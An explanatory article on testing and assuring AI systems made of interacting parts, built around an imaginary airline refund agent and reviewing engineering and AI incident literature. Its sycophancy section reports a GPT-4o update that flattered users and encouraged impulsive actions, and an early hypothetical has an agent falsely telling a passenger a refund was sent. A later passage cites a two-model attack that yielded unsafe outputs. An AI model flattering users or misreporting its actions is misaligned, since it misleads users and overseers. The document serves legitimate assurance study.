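# Testing and assurance of AI systems made of many interacting parts

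## What is being tested, and what trust in it requires

Testing and assurance of AI systems means finding out how a system built around an AI model behaves and whether people have good grounds to rely on it. In commercial and public use, the model usually works alongside search tools, databases, programs that carry out its instructions, programs that check its output, and people who supervise the result.

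A *system* here is a set of parts that work together for some purpose. A *component* is any part that someone can run and test alone, such as the model, a search tool or a checker. Components *interact* when the output or condition of one changes what another does. A system's *environment* is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. For a customer service system, that includes customers, other companies' software and fraudsters.

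### One refund request

An imaginary airline handles refunds with a system of five parts. A policy search tool finds pages in the airline's rules. A language model reads them along with the passenger's request and decides what the passenger should get. An automatic checker compares that decision with the page the model cites. A human reviewer reads a short summary of every payment above $200 and approves or stops the payment. A payment tool then sends the money.

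A passenger buys a $380 ticket and cancels 30 hours later. Under the airline's current rule, passengers get a refund only if they cancel within 24 hours of booking; after that they get a travel credit. The previous rule, which the airline replaced last spring, allowed 48 hours, and the old page is still in the library.

Any of the five parts could go wrong by itself. The search tool could return a page about baggage. The model could miscount the hours, or tell the passenger that the money is on its way without calling the payment tool. The checker could pass a decision that contradicts the page, or block one that follows it. The reviewer could approve everything at the end of a long shift. The payment tool could lose its connection, try again and pay twice. Testers can look for each fault by giving one part prepared cases and watching what it does.

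Suppose none of this happens. The search tool is specified to return the page that best matches the wording of the request, and the old page does. The model applies that page correctly and decides on a full refund, because thirty hours is less than forty-eight. The checker finds that the decision and the page agree. The reviewer reads "within cancellation window, check passed" and approves the refund, as the airline's instructions require. The payment tool sends $380 to the right card, once. The airline has paid a refund that its rule does not allow, yet an inspector who examined each of the five parts separately would find no fault in any of them.

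### Model, agent and deployed system

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and sets out three levels at which testers can examine such a system. The *model* interprets, reasons and selects actions. The *agent* is the model plus its tools, its memory and the loop that feeds each result back to the model so it can act over many steps. The *deployed system* is the agents, tools and people working together in real use. At the airline, this last level includes the checker, the reviewer, the clerk who maintains the policy library and the manager who chose the $200 threshold.

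Testers observe different things at each level. A model tested alone receives a question and gives an answer. An agent produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run, and a small variation early on can change everything that follows. At the level of the deployed system, people's work changes too. Since the airline introduced its agent, the reviewer reads a summary instead of looking up the rule. Richard and colleagues point out that putting an agent into service changes who decides what and who knows what, and so affects how well people and machine perform together, even if the technology stays the same. Their conclusions come from reasoning about how agents and test methods work, not from experiments of their own.

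Much published testing of AI belongs to the first level. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) class a model's benchmark scores for fairness, safety or robustness as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish that the system is safe. They define an "AI system" very broadly, to include procurement, staff incentives and how an organisation reviews its own decisions. This definition brings more causes of harm into the analysis, but it also covers much that nobody can run as a test, which is one reason testers so often fall back on testing only the model.

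### What makes a system complex

A system is complex, in the sense that matters here, when its parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, however many parts it has. An assembly line may have hundreds of stations, but a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier stage, so a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one. The refund agent has a similar loop. When the checker rejects a decision, the model receives the objection and tries again. Testers may have tried the checker only on first drafts, but in use it also has to check drafts that the model has revised to satisfy it.

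An agent's behavior can also depend on its history. If the agent keeps notes between cases, it may record after the Tuesday refund that passengers have 48 hours to cancel, and next week it may decide a similar case from that note without searching. Deleting the old page would then no longer fix the error. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that retains information is not the same test object from one week to the next, even though nobody has declared a change and the version number still matches the one in the test report.

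Finally, some effects do not belong to any single part. Safety researchers call a property *emergent* when, according to Kroll and colleagues, it can be described simply for the whole system but only with great difficulty in terms of its components. Suppose passengers discover and share a wording that reliably brings up the old page, and the airline's refund bill climbs every month. That sentence describes the problem at the level of the system and its customers. A description in terms of components would have to cover the matching method, the library's contents, the checker's rule and the reviewer's instructions, none of which refers to a refund bill.

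The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on such interactions after much of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called the event a "normal" accident, meaning one that arises from the character of the system itself, however rarely. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, counts four failures at the plant. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them singly. Together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow holds that a system is prone to such accidents when its interactions are complex and its parts are *tightly coupled*, meaning that there is little slack, delay or substitution to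 stop a disturbance from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow also grants that accidents from the failure of a single component are far more frequent, which is a good reason to keep testing components.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2012), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes accidents in which no component fails. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to the planet. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The onboard software took the signals to mean that the craft had landed, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines. An engineer says that a component has *failed* when it does not perform its intended function, so failure always depends on some requirement. *Reliability*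 is the probability of meeting the requirements over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of unacceptable losses, and Leveson concludes that it is a property of the system that no component has alone. The airline's policy library fits this account. Nobody had required the library to contain only rules in force, so by this definition it did not fail. The missing requirement concerned how the library and the search tool work together.

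The two accounts disagree about what can be done about it. Perrow thought that some tightly coupled systems with catastrophic potential should be abandoned or radically redesigned. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two dimensions but find his conclusion too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant to the core. But designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control does this by keeping ample space between aircraft, and the airline could do it by holding each refund overnight before paying it. Designers can also prepare for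 an accident without foreseeing every cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats. This position seems stronger, and it implies that the more slack a system has, the fewer of its possible interactions testers must foresee before anyone can reasonably use it.

### Tests, oracles and evaluation

*Testing* means running a system, or part of one, under stated conditions and recording what happens. *Evaluation* means judging that record against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues distinguish both from the decision to put a system into service, which also depends on need, cost and schedule and is usually made by someone outside the test team.

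Evaluation requires a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides if an observed behaviour is acceptable. It may be a rule (never refund more than the ticket price), a known answer (this passenger should get a travel credit), a person, or another model acting as judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the maker of the Claude models, includes a sample refund task that combines several of these. Code checks that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the amount did not exceed $100. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The guide also distinguishes the record of a run from its *outcome*. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

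A test's oracle, the means of deciding whether a run passed, can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The loophole gave the customer a better solution, but the test scored the run as a failure. An airline might well agree with that score. The disagreement would then be about what the system is for, and running the test again would not resolve it.

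Engineers call checking that a system meets its specification *verification*, and checking that a system which meets it does what its users need *validation*. The airline's search tool passes verification because it returns the best-matching page, but it fails validation because the airline needs the rule that is in force. The US Air Force has long divided its testing similarly, according to the National Academies study *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing establishes whether an aircraft meets its technical specifications. Operational testing then measures whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it in the environment where they will use it, and an aircraft that fails goes back to the developmental stage.

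Learned components make verification harder. A programmer can write down what the payment tool must do in a page or two. For a model trained on examples, the data serve as the specification, according to the National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. It also depends on the situations in use resembling those in the data, and engineers call a mismatch *distribution shift*. Validation is limited too, because whoever designs the trial has to anticipate the conditions of use. Kroll and colleagues argue that neither verification nor validation generally captures how a complex system will behave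 in use.

### Trust and assurance

People may trust a system more or less than it deserves. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service after its grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for a US defence research institute, Tate (2021) cites this as an argument that is aimed at public psychology and is irrelevant to a regulator. Tate calls a system *trustworthy* to the extent that it dependably does its intended tasks well and avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

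The condition about people is the easiest to overlook. Tate describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment. Similarly, the airline's reviewer might open the policy page and notice its date when observed in a trial, but accepts "check passed" without opening the page on an ordinary day with forty summaries waiting.

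Tate calls a system *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Assurance therefore depends on who must be convinced, how much confidence the stakes require, and how much confidence the evidence supports in that context. The National Academies committee recommended that the Air Force adopt this framework. It preferred the term "justified confidence", which users build by degrees, to "trust", because crews had tended to treat trust in hardware as all or nothing. An assurance case justifies this confidence in writing by setting out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them.

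The airline's finance director might tolerate one wrong payment in two hundred, since each costs a few hundred dollars. A regulator concerned with passengers' rights might tolerate far fewer wrongful refusals. Both would want to know whether results from a month of ordinary cancellations still hold in a week when a storm closes three airports and the airline rewrites its rules overnight. What evidence would justify relying on such a system, and under which conditions?

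## Testing in layers: the parts, their connections and the whole

Engineers usually gather this kind of evidence in layers, starting with the smallest parts. A *component test* runs one part alone on prepared inputs. An *integration test* joins two or more parts and checks what passes between them. A *system test* runs the whole assembly on complete tasks. For an agent, this is usually an *end-to-end evaluation*, in which testers judge both the final result and the steps leading to it.

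### What each layer can detect

At the imaginary airline, a component test of the payment tool might cut its connection halfway through a payment and count how many payments arrive. A component test of the model might give it 500 refund requests, each with the correct policy page attached, and compare its decisions with those of an experienced clerk. These tests detect mistakes that a part makes by itself, but they can't detect the error with the expired 48-hour rule, because the tester chose the policy page and the search tool never ran.

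Integration tests detect mismatches between parts that each work as designed. If the model writes amounts in dollars and the payment tool reads them as cents, a $380 refund becomes $3.80. Integration tests could also reveal the expired rule, if someone connected the search tool to the real library and tried a case on which the old and new rules disagree, such as a cancellation after 30 hours. Testing cancellations after 10 or 60 hours would miss the problem, since both rules give the same answer.

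Other faults appear only when the whole system runs together. The model may learn to satisfy the checker with a worse answer on its second attempt, a note in the agent's memory may cause bad decisions a week later, or the reviewer may start approving work without reading it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that developers find it hard to tell an integration test from a true end-to-end test when the application is only partly in place. If the airline's testers replace the reviewer with a script that approves everything, they are running a large integration test, which cannot show how the reviewer behaves.

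### Why the cheap tests come first

Suppose each of the airline's five parts can be in ten relevantly different conditions. Testing each part alone in every condition takes 50 runs. Testing every pair of parts in every combination of conditions takes 1,000, since there are ten pairs with a hundred combinations each. Testing all five parts together in every combination takes 100,000, and these are the runs that need a working database, simulated passengers and often a person to judge the result. No team does all of them, so a team has to choose a few hundred, and it chooses better once it knows which parts are sound.

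Faults also hide each other. If the model miscounts the hours in one case out of ten, testers can't easily tell whether a wrong refund at the end of a run came from that error or from the policy library. Removing the simple faults first makes failures in full runs easier to diagnose. Components should therefore be tested early, though this doesn't mean they should get most of the effort.

When a system test fails, testers work backwards through the trajectory. They replace one part's output with a value known to be right, leave everything else alone, and see if the failure disappears. At the airline, they would start from the $380 that should have been a travel credit. The log shows that the model read the old page, so they rerun the model with the current page. It now chooses a credit, which means the model is not at fault. They rerun the search and get the old page again, as the search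 tool's specification requires, so the fault must lie between the library and the search tool.

Developers need to know where a failure happens to decide what to repair. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a system that leaks private data. Component tests and logs can show whether the leak happens when the agent uses a tool or when it writes its answer, and therefore whether developers should repair the tool's safeguards, the output filter, the model's standing instructions or all of them.

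Tracing a failure to its cause is slower with agents than with ordinary software. Huo and colleagues note that an agent repairing a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and that a misreading at the start may do no visible harm until the end. A failed test may also pass on the next run. To reproduce the failure, testers have to record the random choices and the tools' replies and play them back. Current test software does little to support this.

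### Testing a part that nobody can fully specify

Testers can check the payment tool against a page or two of requirements. The model has no such document, as the National Academies committee explained, but testers can still determine much of its behaviour.

Testers can begin where the model connects to other parts, with an *interface contract* that states what one part may send to another and what it must return. However the model reasons, its instruction to the payment tool must contain a valid booking number, an amount between zero and the ticket price, and a code that lets the tool recognise a repeated request. A short program can check all this on every run, in testing and in daily use. A contract for the search tool might require it to return only pages in force on the date of booking, which would have prevented the mistaken refund.

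Contracts are harder to write when the parts communicate in ordinary language. A model decides when to use a tool from its description, so the description works as a contract even though nobody wrote it as one. The tool's supplier can also change the description without notice.

Inside those edges, testers use cases with known answers. The most useful are close to a boundary, such as cancellations one minute before and one minute after the 24-hour limit. A clerk has to supply each answer, which limits the number of cases. One run per case is not enough, because the model's output is partly random. A model that decides a certain case wrongly one time in twenty passes a single run 95% of the time, and even twenty runs produce the error at least once only about 64% of the time. Several different replies may also be acceptable, so it is better to compare the decision and the amount than the wording.

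A third technique, *metamorphic testing*, does not require the tester to know the correct answer. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an introduction to the method. A *metamorphic relation* states how the output must change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. Once a relation is written down, a computer can generate as many pairs of inputs as the tester wants. *LLMORPH* (Cho and Ruberto, 2026) describes a tool that applied 36 such relations to three language models on four sets of language tasks without any human-labelled answers.

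For an agent, the comparison should concern what it did. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs two descriptions of a task if both should leave the outside system in the same final state, such as one booked meeting, regardless of the agent's steps or wording. The airline could write several such relations. A polite request and an angry one with the same facts should lead to the same payment. Moving both the booking and the cancellation forward by three hours should not change the payment. Cancelling later should never bring a larger refund.

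The refund in the running example satisfies all three relations because the agent applies the old rule to everyone. Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency, so they miss an error the agent makes consistently. Testers would expose this one if they checked that removing an expired page from the library doesn't change any decision. But they would first have to think of expired pages, and then they could have put the requirement into the search tool's contract. Metamorphic testing saves testers from having to find correct answers, but they still have to imagine what might go wrong.

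These methods work best together. *AgentAssay* (2026) combines contracts and metamorphic relations with a statistical comparison of an agent's current behaviour and its recorded past behaviour. The comparison can reveal a change even when nobody can say what the right behaviour would be.

### Five places where agents break the old assumptions

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers and describes five mismatches between what classical testing assumes and how agents behave.

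| Mismatch | What classical testing assumes | What happens with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result. | It may search twice on Monday and once on Tuesday for an identical request. |
| Decomposition | Tests of parts and of a limited set of connections support a claim about the whole. | Failures often arise from the way model, memory, tools and people work together. |
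| Specification | Someone can write each requirement as a property to check. | "Pass difficult cases to a person" depends on the case and on what came before. |
| Environment | Stable stand-ins can represent the outside world. | Rules, other companies' software and customers' habits keep changing. |
| Temporal | A result from before release stays valid. | Stored notes, model updates and new working routines can make it out of date. |

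Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that the break with the past is less sharp than the table suggests. Engineers never assumed that sound parts would automatically make a sound whole. Programmers of distributed software have long dealt with tests that pass one day and fail the next, and designers of physical control systems are used to changing surroundings. Mirto and colleagues consider three problems new or much worse: nobody can list the acceptable trajectories of an agent that chooses freely among actions, its parts communicate through language without a formal definition, and its memory makes its behaviour depend on history. They still see limited uses for the classical methods: component tests for parts with stable inputs and outputs, contract tests for connections between pieces of software, and strict control over changes to models and tools. None of these alone is enough to extend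 assurance from the parts to a whole trajectory.

They also gave each of the 262 papers one main label to show where researchers have put their effort. Behaviour, meaning roughly how well an agent carries out its tasks, accounts for 105 papers, followed by safety with 61, interaction among several agents with 47, and evidence for regulators and auditors with 35. Only 14 mainly concern validity over time, meaning whether a test result still holds after the system or its surroundings have changed. In 190 of the papers, the system under study involved no people, so most of this literature does not cover the system as deployed.

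The counts measure the volume of published work, not its quality, and a single reviewer did the screening. Having few papers on a topic might also mean that older methods already suffice. That seems unlikely for validity over time, because Mirto and colleagues found no settled way to decide which changes to an agent's tools or memory should invalidate an earlier result. An airline that rewrites its refund rules every spring, for example, would need a way to decide this.

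### When layers add up

Layers of testing multiply each other's protection if they miss faults independently, so that escaping one layer makes a fault no more likely to escape the next. Developers often speak as if their layers work this way. Suppose a system contains 1,000 faults, and each of three independent layers misses 10% of the faults that reach it. The first layer leaves 100 faults, the second leaves 10 and the third leaves 1, or 0.1% of the total.

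Now suppose that no layer can detect 50 of the 1,000 faults. Each layer still misses 10% overall, made up of these 50 and another 50 of its own. The layers catch almost all of the other 950 faults, since each has about a 5% chance of escaping any one layer and so roughly one chance in 7,000 of escaping all three. But the 50 undetectable faults all reach the public, so about 5% of the faults now get through, fifty times as many as before. Adding a fourth layer that also misses these 50 would make almost no difference.

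Testers who measured each of the three layers separately would find a 10% miss rate in both situations. To tell the situations apart, they have to put the same known faults through all three layers and count how many are missed by all three.

A *common cause* is one weakness that makes several parts or several checks fail together. The airline's three checks on a refund are the model's own reading of the rule, the automatic checker and the human reviewer. All three depend on the page that the search tool returned, so one expired page makes all three fail. A fourth check that compared the decision with the same page would not help, but one that compared the page's date with the current list of rules could remove the whole problem, even if it were a crude program that missed many other faults. Checks that miss different faults can together catch more than independent checks would. If each of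 the three layers missed 10% of faults but no fault escaped more than one layer, nothing would get through.

### Programs written apart that fail together

The best-known test of independence predates language models and involved *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Some engineers also concluded that if two versions agree, a tester can accept the answer without working out the correct one.

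John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

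Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, to calculate how often failures should coincide by chance. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, can be calculated in the same way, and the probability that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. This predicts about 126 joint failures in a million cases. They observed 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

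In a first analysis of the shared mistakes, Knight and Leveson found that every one involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university cannot explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Roughly half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suspected that ordinary debugging removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, in which case testing makes the remaining faults more alike.

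Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than is often assumed. They wrote that it held for this one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that redundancy might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of N-version programming objected so strongly that the two published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of these never failed in the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, 115 joint failures would have been expected, but 429 occurred. Most of the failures arose when the programs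 had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a flat triangle, a much smaller circle can enclose them.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful in practice. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, so voting worked very well against failures that one program didn't share with the others. But the 32% of groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum. Voting did not correct the geometric mistake when two of a group's three programs shared it.

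### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many AI systems now use one language model to check another, or ask several and take the majority's answer. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

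Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one, and the best models will be marked wrong most often. That could explain some of the pattern but hardly all of it, since similar results appear in tasks without an answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, from three companies, on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

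Voting among models is less reliable when they make the same mistakes. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority in more than 99% of cases. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which made the error look like a consensus.

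Deliberately varying the models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and compared where the rest went wrong. On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value, the share rose to 72%. A vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have brought. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions to the models made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made little.

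A different model is therefore a better second opinion than the same model with a new prompt, but neither is close to an independent check. The programs' failures coincided most on extreme inputs, where a second opinion would be most useful. The same weakness affects tests that use a model as the oracle. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. At the airline, a database query that reads the amount paid and the date of the rule would be a better check where the question allows one, because it shares none of a model's reasoning patterns.

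### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By late Sunday it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within days, and said that its view of the causes was an early one.

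The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this fault, because it came from combining them.

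The combined model then went through four kinds of review. It generally did well on prepared questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers about grave subjects such as suicide, so they mostly did not cover excessive agreement with ordinary users. Some of the experts who spent time talking with the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. Finally, a small number of real users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, and they seemed to like it.

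OpenAI weighed the good numbers against the experts' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the measures that OpenAI uses in such trials. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well in both training and the trial. The experts used a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, and they gave the only warning.

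The fault could have been measured. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not reached the release process. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls this kind of blindness "incidental", meaning that a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has used it. OpenAI has since begun adding tests for sycophancy and has promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

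### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. This time the faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 to how the company distributed traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

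A separate misconfiguration on August 25 occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The history of the remaining bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software that selects each next word sometimes dropped the most probable one, and they installed a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed a real fault, which they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed users to another bug that the workaround had been hiding, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

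Anthropic usually relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a gradual release that begins with a small group. The evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They could also easily miss a decline this small. As a rough example, suppose a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and half of those answers turn from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.4 points, but chance alone can easily move it by more than one point. Spot checks and small first groups can also miss a rare, intermittent fault.

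Users complained about the effects of the three bugs from early August, but at first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

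Some of the remedies were narrow, such as a test for unexpected characters before each release. Anthropic also replaced the approximate method of word selection with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. In a larger change, the company committed to running its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems that serve its customers. A benchmark on a correctly configured server can show that the model is sound, but it does not cover requests that go to other servers.

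## Whether tested parts make a trustworthy whole

Suppose the airline's engineers test each of the five parts thoroughly, repair every fault they find and finish with five clean reports. They would like to conclude that the refund system pays passengers what the rules allow. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each part passes its tests.
2. Each part behaves inside the system as it did in the test.
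3. The engineers have specified how the parts affect each other.
4. If the parts behave and interact in this way, passengers get what the rules allow.

The five reports support only premise 1. In the $380 refund case, premise 4 was false because every part did its job, but the airline did not apply the rule in force.

Engineers routinely infer that a system is trustworthy from tests of its parts, usually with good reason. Richard and colleagues explain that in staged testing each level of assembly inherits the assurance gained at the level below, so testers need to examine only what the new level adds. They name two conditions for this. First, a part's tested behaviour must reliably predict its behaviour in the system, so that any departure is limited and engineers can trace it to the integration. Second, engineers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts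 and their specified interactions.

Richard and colleagues argue that assemblies of agents weaken both conditions because the interface between two agents forms during the run. It consists of what one agent writes and how the other interprets it. In conventional software, designers fix the interface between two parts in advance, so testers can test against it.

### What a part receives inside the system

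In its component test, the airline's model received the correct policy page with each of the 500 requests. In daily use, it works from the pages the search tool finds, its own notes from last week, and the checker's objections to its first draft.

Suppose the search tool finds the right page 95% of the time. The model decides correctly 99% of the time when given the right page, but only 20% of the time when given a wrong one. The system is then right in 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 of all cases, or about 95%. The engineers can calculate this only if they have measured how often the model decides correctly with wrong pages, which neither part's own test required. This measurement repairs premise 2 for one connection. The repair is much harder when five agents write to each other freely and each agent's output depends on what it has stored.

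Parts can also contradict each other even when each one is correct. Richard and colleagues give a military example in which three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid, but the plans are based on different positions and timetables for the same forces, and the conflict arises only when someone combines them. At the airline, one agent might correctly handle a request to move a passenger to tomorrow's flight while another correctly handles a request to refund the ticket.

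Safeguards can also fail when models are combined. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs in 43% of attempts by using two models together, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The attack was deliberate, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary use, but it shows that a low rate for each model doesn't guarantee a low rate for the pair.

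The order in which agents speak can change the result. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, describes an experiment in which four agents with different roles, such as regulator and risk manager, discussed synthetic credit applications in turn, and the last one decided. The experimenters tried all 24 orders without changing the agents or their instructions. With a small open model, the share of applications approved ranged from 67% to above 95%. For larger models, the paper gives a range of 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the agents voted separately, the order no longer mattered, but a small model acting as judge then approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores.

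### The arithmetic of long chains

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error. Over 100 steps, the chance falls to 36.6%. To complete 95% of its 50-step runs without an error, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. The difference between 99% and 99.9% determines whether the agent is useful over a long run, but a component test with a few hundred cases can barely detect it.

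The calculation relies on three assumptions that do not hold in real systems: every step is necessary, errors are never corrected later, and errors at different steps are independent.

If the agent notices and repairs four out of five errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the agent completes 90.5% of its 50-step runs. Recovery depends largely on whether errors remain recognisable. Richard and colleagues observe that an error can gain authority from each agent that passes it on, and that whether it grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. An agent that finds the expired 48-hour rule in a search result can check the date on the page. Once that agent has written "passengers have 48 hours" in a shared note, the next agent has no date to check.

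Correlation can also raise the share of successful runs. If each of the 50 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, the share of flawless runs can lie anywhere from 50%, when no two errors occur in the same run, to 99%, when all the errors occur in the same 1% of runs.

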